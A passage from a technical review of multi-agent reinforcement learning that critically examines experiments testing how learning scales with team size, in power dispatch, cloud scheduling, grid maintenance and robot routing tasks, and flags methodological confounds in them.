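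## Testing how learning changes as agents are added

For a team of 50 or 100 agents, the error bound is often larger than any return the team could achieve, so finding out how such a team will learn requires training it at several sizes. Adding agents usually also changes the difficulty of the task, the amount of training data and the number of actions available to each agent, and any of these changes can hide an effect of team size or be mistaken for one.

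### Changing N and nothing else

The power-dispatch simulator in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* shows how to add agents without changing the difficulty of the task. N generators adjust their output every two seconds to follow a fluctuating load at low cost. When N doubles, the load, total capacity, inertia and wind fluctuations double too, so a given percentage imbalance affects the grid's frequency as it did before. Automatic generation control, a standard controller that does not learn, scores between −18.36 and −18.53 at every size from 10 to 1,500 generators, which confirms that the task stays equally hard.

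The same paper's cloud-scheduling task fails this check. Each of N dispatchers sends arriving jobs to one of N servers, and the simulator sets the arrival rate so that the servers stay 80–85% busy. With up to 20 agents, each agent picks a server. From 50 agents on, each agent picks a group of servers, and a fixed rule places the job within that group. Dispatching at random scores −52.85 with 20 agents and −37.98 with 50, so the task became easier for any policy. Running a non-learning baseline at every size reveals this and takes almost no compute.

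How the amount of training data needed changes with N also depends on the unit used to measure it. Yang and Liu report that their method comes within 10% of its final reward in 5.4 training episodes with 10 dispatchers and 6.3 with 1,500, so the number of episodes appears almost independent of N. But each episode contains 12 simulated runs of the system with 10 agents and only one with 1,500. The larger team therefore needed about a tenth as much simulated time (19,000 steps against 194,000) but about four times as many agent decisions for training (2.8 million against 650,000). All the agents share one network, so every extra agent supplies more data for the same weights. An operator who must train on a physical system should count system time, while someone paying for computation should count decisions.

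Three further choices affect what a test can show:

- **Reference score.** While N is small, a central learner or an exact solution can show how far the team falls short. At larger sizes the reference has to be a heuristic or a known good policy, and the score should be reward per agent.
- **Team sizes.** If N doubles or triples each time, the cost of reaching a fixed score can go on logarithmic axes, where the slope is the exponent that a theorem predicts.
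- **Seeds.** Teams often either succeed completely or fail completely. If a method succeeds on three seeds out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten out of ten raises that limit to 74%.

Tuning can also distort the comparison. If the tester tunes settings at one size and keeps them, the method may fail at other sizes only because the settings no longer suit it. Tuning at every size avoids this, but the amount of tuning grows with the number of sizes.

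### Machines on paths and grids

Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the maintenance machines on paths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 machines and on square grids of 9, 16, 36 and 64. Each critic took input from the machines within κ links, for κ from 0 to 3, and used hashing to compress it into a fixed number of features. Hashing assigns inputs to features in a fixed but arbitrary way. Every run had 3,000 training steps, followed by 300 test steps in which each machine took its most probable action. The study used three seeds per size.

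With 16 features, the path machines earned less as their view widened, from 0.676 per step at κ = 1 to 0.566 at κ = 2 and 0.392 at κ = 3. A team that always services earns about 0.68, so κ = 1 was close to the best that could be expected. With 32 features, every κ from 1 to 3 reached about 0.676 on paths, and with 64 features the same was true on grids. With the same amount of data, tabular critics reached at most 0.369 on paths and stayed near 0.058 on grids, which is what a team earns if no one services anything.

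These averages pool all four sizes. The results for separate grids, here with 32 features, show how much they hide.

| Machines | Most machines in one critic's view at κ = 3 | Reward at κ = 1 | Reward at κ = 2 | Reward at κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.680 | 0.575 ± 0.210 | 0.680 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.058 |
| 36 | 23 | 0.673 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 64 | 25 | 0.675 | 0.263 ± 0.403 | 0.058 |

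At κ = 1, reward per machine does not depend on N. At κ = 3, 32 features are enough for nine machines but too few for any larger grid. Grid edges could explain this difference, because most machines in a small grid are near an edge and have fewer neighbours. The number of machines the critic covers grows from 9 to 25 across these grids and would not grow further, so a 400-machine grid should be no harder to represent than the 64-machine one. A test to isolate N should use rings, or grids whose edges wrap around, so that every agent has the same neighbourhood at every size.

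The entry 0.263 ± 0.403 is consistent with one run that earned about 0.675 and two that earned about 0.058 each. Its interval, −0.14 to 0.67, describes neither outcome. The number of successful runs would be more informative.

The flat column at κ = 1 is weaker support for the theorem on truncated critics than it appears. The machines do not meet the theorem's weak-interaction condition. They all share one actor and one critic, whose weights receive about seven times as many updates on the largest grid as on the smallest. The experiment therefore does not measure how many steps separate policies would need. Zhang and colleagues chose this environment from five candidates because it showed the trade-off most clearly, and they tuned the settings on 16 machines with two of the three seeds used in the final runs. They warn that the shape of the curves may differ elsewhere.

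### Measuring the noise directly

Yang and Liu tested whether gradient noise grows as predicted in a one-step game where the exact gradient is known. Each of N agents puts one unit of demand on one of N resources. The team's cost is the sum, over resources, of the squared load divided by the capacity, with capacities drawn between 0.5 and 1.5. The agents kept fixed random policies. For each N, Yang and Liu drew 4,000 joint actions and compared the gradient estimates with the true gradient, over five random draws of capacities and policies.

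The variance of the usual estimate grew from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. That growth corresponds to an exponent of about 1.1 in the number of agents, close to the predicted linear growth. The variance of the guidance signal, which compares each resource's load with a reference, levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents on.

But the number of samples also depends on the size of the gradient, which in this game shrinks as agents are added. Each added agent brings a new resource, so an agent with 1,500 resources chooses any one of them with a probability of about 1/1,500. Each component of its gradient is proportional to that probability. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of N terms of order 1/N², so it shrinks as 1/N.

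For large N, the calculated variance is about 3.8N for the usual signal and 2.1 for the guidance, which matches the measurements. The calculated squared gradients are about 3/N and 0.2/N. An agent must therefore sample about 1.2N² joint actions with the usual signal, or 9N with the guidance, before the noise falls to the size of the gradient.

| Agents | Samples needed, usual estimate | Samples needed, guidance |
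|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,000 | 900 |
| 1,500 | 2.8 million | 14,000 |

Guidance is a large improvement, but the number of samples still grew with N even though the variance stayed constant. To test whether this growth comes from the gradient's size or from the other agents' choices, each agent could choose among the same small number of resources, say five, at every N. The gradient would then keep its size, so any growth would come from the other agents' choices.

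### Scheduling and power dispatch with 1,500 agents

The largest tests use the full simulators, with neural policies and guidance. In both tasks every agent observes the whole system, or a summary of it when there are 200 or more agents, so only the choice of action is decentralised. Best-Fit is a central rule that puts each job on the fullest server that can take it. The greedy power controller chooses the generators' actions one after another to minimise the predicted cost of the next step.

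| Agents | Scheduling: guided | Best-Fit | Random | Power: guided | Automatic control | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.19 | −12.15 | −50.82 | −13.99 | −18.53 | −19.66 |
| 20 | −12.49 | −11.58 | −52.85 | −14.49 | −18.53 | −19.97 |
| 50 | −11.13 | −10.88 | −37.98 | −14.35 | −18.46 | −18.40 |
| 200 | −10.51 | −10.58 | −32.40 | −14.72 | −18.36 | −17.70 |
| 1,000 | −10.36 | −10.55 | −29.49 | −16.92 | −18.42 | −18.11 |
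| 1,500 | −10.41 | −10.66 | −29.01 | −13.83 | −18.49 | −18.15 |

In scheduling, the guided agents trail Best-Fit at 10 agents. At 200 they lead by 0.07, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.11 between seeds. At 1,500 they lead by 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The reward penalises energy use, but Best-Fit ignores how efficient each server is, so beating it does not show that the agents are near the optimum. In power dispatch, the guided agents win at every size, with no clear trend as agents are added. The standard deviation between seeds is large there, ranging from 0.8 to 1.9.

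Other settings change along with N in each column. The networks are eight times wider at 200 agents than at 10, and the clipping limit on policy updates doubles at 50. In scheduling, with up to 50 agents, the weight on the guidance falls during training, but with 100 or more it stays at 0.9. In power dispatch it is 0.9 at every size. Yang and Liu also choose the checkpoint with the best average score on the ten test seeds and report its score on those same seeds, which makes every learned result look slightly better than it is.

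The experiments show that teams of this size can learn good policies quickly. On a laptop, the 1,500 dispatchers reached the convergence threshold in about 35 minutes. The theorem behind the method does not fully cover this result, partly because it does not account for neural network error.

### Independent learners, central critics and sequential updates

Yang and Liu compare their guided method with MAPPO, which trains with a central critic, and IPPO, whose critic uses only local information. They test 2, 5 and 10 dispatchers, with five seeds each. All three methods use linear policies and critics. The two baselines train for 500 episodes and the guided method for 200.

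| Agents | Guided | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | similar | similar | similar |
| 5 | −10.97 ± 0.38 | −21.63 ± 0.77 | −23.04 ± 0.29 |
| 10 | −9.69 ± 0.23 | −29.40 ± 2.07 | −28.71 ± 2.81 |

The gap widens with N, as the noise theorem predicts. The central critic has no clear benefit, since MAPPO is slightly ahead at five agents and the two are indistinguishable at ten. The scores don't match those from the larger tests, where the neural guided policy scored −13.19 with ten agents and Best-Fit scored −12.15. Yang and Liu do not explain the difference, so it is safer not to compare scores between the two experiments.

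Noise from other agents explains at most part of the baselines' trouble. Yang and Liu switched to linear models because neural MAPPO and IPPO had failed in about 20 training runs with five and two agents, and with two agents only one teammate adds noise. They list other causes, including servers of unequal speed, changing arrival rates and two very different kinds of job. They left MAPPO and IPPO out of the larger tests because the methods "fail to converge at these scales", but they document failures only with two or five agents, so any claim about how either method would perform with 100 dispatchers is an extrapolation.

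There is even less evidence on how N affects sequential updates. The benchmarks that Zhong and colleagues used for HAPPO and related methods reach 27 agents, but the larger teams play different games from the smaller ones, so comparing them mixes the effect of team size with other differences between the games. Taking turns always requires N updates one after another, but these benchmarks can't show how much it improves reward as N grows. The power-dispatch simulator would be a reasonable place to test this, because the difficulty of the task stays constant and simultaneous changes could easily overshoot. However, the simulator limits the generators' combined change in each step to a fixed 1.7% of capacity, which may hide the overshoot.

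### Varying the sample instead of the team

Anand and colleagues tested SUBSAMPLE-MFQ by varying k, the number of sampled agents, while keeping the team size fixed. In the first task, eight local agents and one global agent move on a 6 × 6 grid, and the global agent's position determines where the others earn the most. Reward rose with k towards its value at k = 8, when all the local agents are sampled. The second task, Gaussian squeeze, models traffic in which agents try to keep their lanes evenly loaded. Training time grew steeply with k in a team of eight, and reward rose with k in a team of 50.

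Both tasks are flawed tests of the theory. The grid task has 36 local states and 4 actions, so the table the theorem covers would have about 8 × 10¹⁴ entries at k = 8. The runs used a server with 12 gigabytes of memory, so they must have stored only part of that table or used a more compact method.

In the squeeze task, as the appendix defines it, an agent's action changes no one's state and incurs no penalty as long as it is no larger than the agent's own state. Always choosing 0 is therefore optimal, whatever the other agents do, so a rise in reward with k cannot come from better information about them. It more likely comes from noise in estimating each table entry from 20 simulated transitions. Experiments can check for this problem by including a policy that ignores all the other agents. If it scores as well as the learned one, the task does not test coordination.

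The theorem's most distinctive result is that, for a fixed k, the shortfall stops growing as the team grows. Testing this would require a fixed k, say 10, and teams of 20, 200 and 2,000. The computation needed for training depends only on k, so the larger teams would add little beyond the final evaluation. The task should require agents to match one another's choices, as the supervisor and workers must. Agents should share a sample in one set of runs and draw their own in another. If the argument about separate samples is right, only the runs with a shared sample will approach the optimum as k grows.

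### Six robots

Dai and colleagues compare their neural algorithm with the best benchmark in these experiments, a central method that computes exact gradients, but they do not vary N. Six robots travel through a network of paths to a common destination. Each robot receives a penalty of 0.5 for every step before it arrives, plus up to another 0.5 in proportion to the share of the team using the same path at the same time.

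On both networks tested, the robots came close to the central method's return in less computing time. Larger batches of samples (4, 6 and 8 on one network, and 8, 10 and 20 on the other) improved the results further. Cutting off communication with robots 2 and 5 hurt performance more than cutting it off with robots 1 and 4.

The collision penalty makes the reward depend on combinations of actions. With two robots at the same place, the average reward for one step is −1 if both move and −0.5 in the other three cases, so no sum of one term per robot can reproduce it. The theorem's assumption of additive values is therefore unlikely to hold, and the proof probably does not cover the setting that produced the good result. Since the penalty depends on the share of the team rather than the number of robots, the same task could run with 3, 12 or 24 robots without changing the reward per robot. With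 24 robots, the central reference would need much more computation because it computes exact gradients over the joint actions.

### Predictions against measurements

| Prediction | What the experiments varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the usual gradient estimate grows in proportion to N | N from 5 to 1,500 | Seen, with exponent about 1.1 |
| Guidance keeps the noise constant | N from 5 to 1,500 | Seen from 100 agents on, but the gradient itself shrank |
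| Critics limited to κ links work equally well in large and small teams | Grids of 9 to 64 machines | Seen at κ = 1, with shared weights and outside the theorem's conditions |
| Shortfall from sampling k agents does not grow with N | k only | Not tested |
| Neural critics need widths and updates that grow with N | Nothing; N was 6 | Not tested |
| Simultaneous updates need smaller steps as N grows | Nothing in isolation | Not tested |
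| Samples grow exponentially when all agents must agree | Nothing | Not tested |

The last row would be the easiest to fill. The N-agent version of the two-agent game has a known optimum of 2 and is predicted to take about 5 × 2ᴺ episodes at uniform play, so teams of 4, 8 and 12 would be enough to check the exponent. The game would also serve as a control, because a method that appears to solve it at N = 20 without guidance or a central search probably has access to information the tester overlooked. Non-interacting copies of a one-agent task would be the opposite control, because any extra episodes needed there would be due to the method.

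None of these results comes from a deployed system. The scheduling simulator comes closest, with server types modelled on Amazon's cloud and job sizes calibrated to the heavy-tailed demand in a published Google trace. The power simulator takes its generators' costs and limits from a public test system. Real operation would add delayed messages, failed agents and the consequences of exploring with live equipment. The test with 1,500 simulated dispatchers sharing one network included none of these.

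### Signs of failure

- **Reward stuck at a low value.** The machines that earned 0.058 had settled on never servicing. If one of them switches to always servicing, the team's total rises by about 0.6 per step, so this is not an equilibrium and the critics are at fault. In the two-agent game at (b,b), no single switch helps, and better critics would change nothing. The tester can tell these cases apart by retraining one agent with the others fixed, and then a pair together.
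- **Seeds that split into two groups.** A wide interval around a middling average, as on the 64-machine grid, usually means that some runs succeeded and others failed.
- **Policies that become certain too early.** In one MAPPO run with five servers, entropy fell from 1.59, almost the maximum of 1.61, to 0.26, and the agents settled on a poor choice. In Yang and Liu's runs of this kind, performance did not recover.
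- **A critic that explains little.** With fewer, larger batches the policies stayed random enough, but the critic accounted for at most 30% of the variation in returns. An intermediate setting oscillated for 1,000 episodes.
- **Gradients that disagree.** Two gradient estimates from separate halves of a batch should point in similar directions. If their agreement fades as N grows while the batch stays the same size, the signal is disappearing into the noise, and this can show up before the reward does.
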